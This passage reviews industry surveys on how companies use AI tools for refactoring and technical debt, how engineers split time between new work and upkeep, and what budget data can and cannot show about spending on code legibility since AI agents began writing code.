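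Companies are using AI for cleanup as well. In a KPMG survey, 52% of respondents had adopted or tried AI tools for refactoring or analysing old code, though KPMG says few companies use AI to modernize the overall design of their systems. About 55% said engineers had spent 20% to 40% of their time on technical debt in the past year. If that is accurate, these companies spend a lot of engineering time on technical debt, but few track it formally.

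Surveys conflict on how engineers now divide their time. Jellyfish (2026), which sells software for managing engineering teams, reports that teams further along in adopting AI have more time for new work and spend less time on upkeep. That could mean that agents do the upkeep faster or that teams are neglecting it. One manager in its survey warned that teams might ship more while accumulating more technical debt. But BSSw, a website for scientific programmers, summarizes a 2025 survey by the software-security company Chainguard in which engineers said they spent 16% of their week writing code and building features, and the rest on maintenance, security repairs and similar chores. The two surveys probably counted different things as upkeep, and both companies sell products that promise to save engineers' time.

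DX's *How are engineering leaders approaching 2026 AI tooling budgets?* surveyed 50 people who control engineering budgets and found more money for AI tools and more pressure to show returns. We can't infer from this growth how spending on legibility is changing, but the pressure could hurt legibility because its returns are hard to show. Deloitte found that 89% of technology leaders put no more than a quarter of their technology budget into AI, and that companies were spreading money across competing priorities. In LeadDev's *The engineering leadership report 2026*, 16% of engineering leaders chose modernizing old systems and 11% chose reducing complexity, compared with 25% for improving reliability and operations.

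None of these figures tracks the same companies' spending on legibility before and after they adopted AI. GitClear found that programmers now change long-untouched code much less often, which suggests that companies are doing less upkeep, but this doesn't measure spending. Companies could measure any change in spending from their own records by comparing the hours people spend on cleanup, and the computing they buy for it, before and after agents began writing most of the code.
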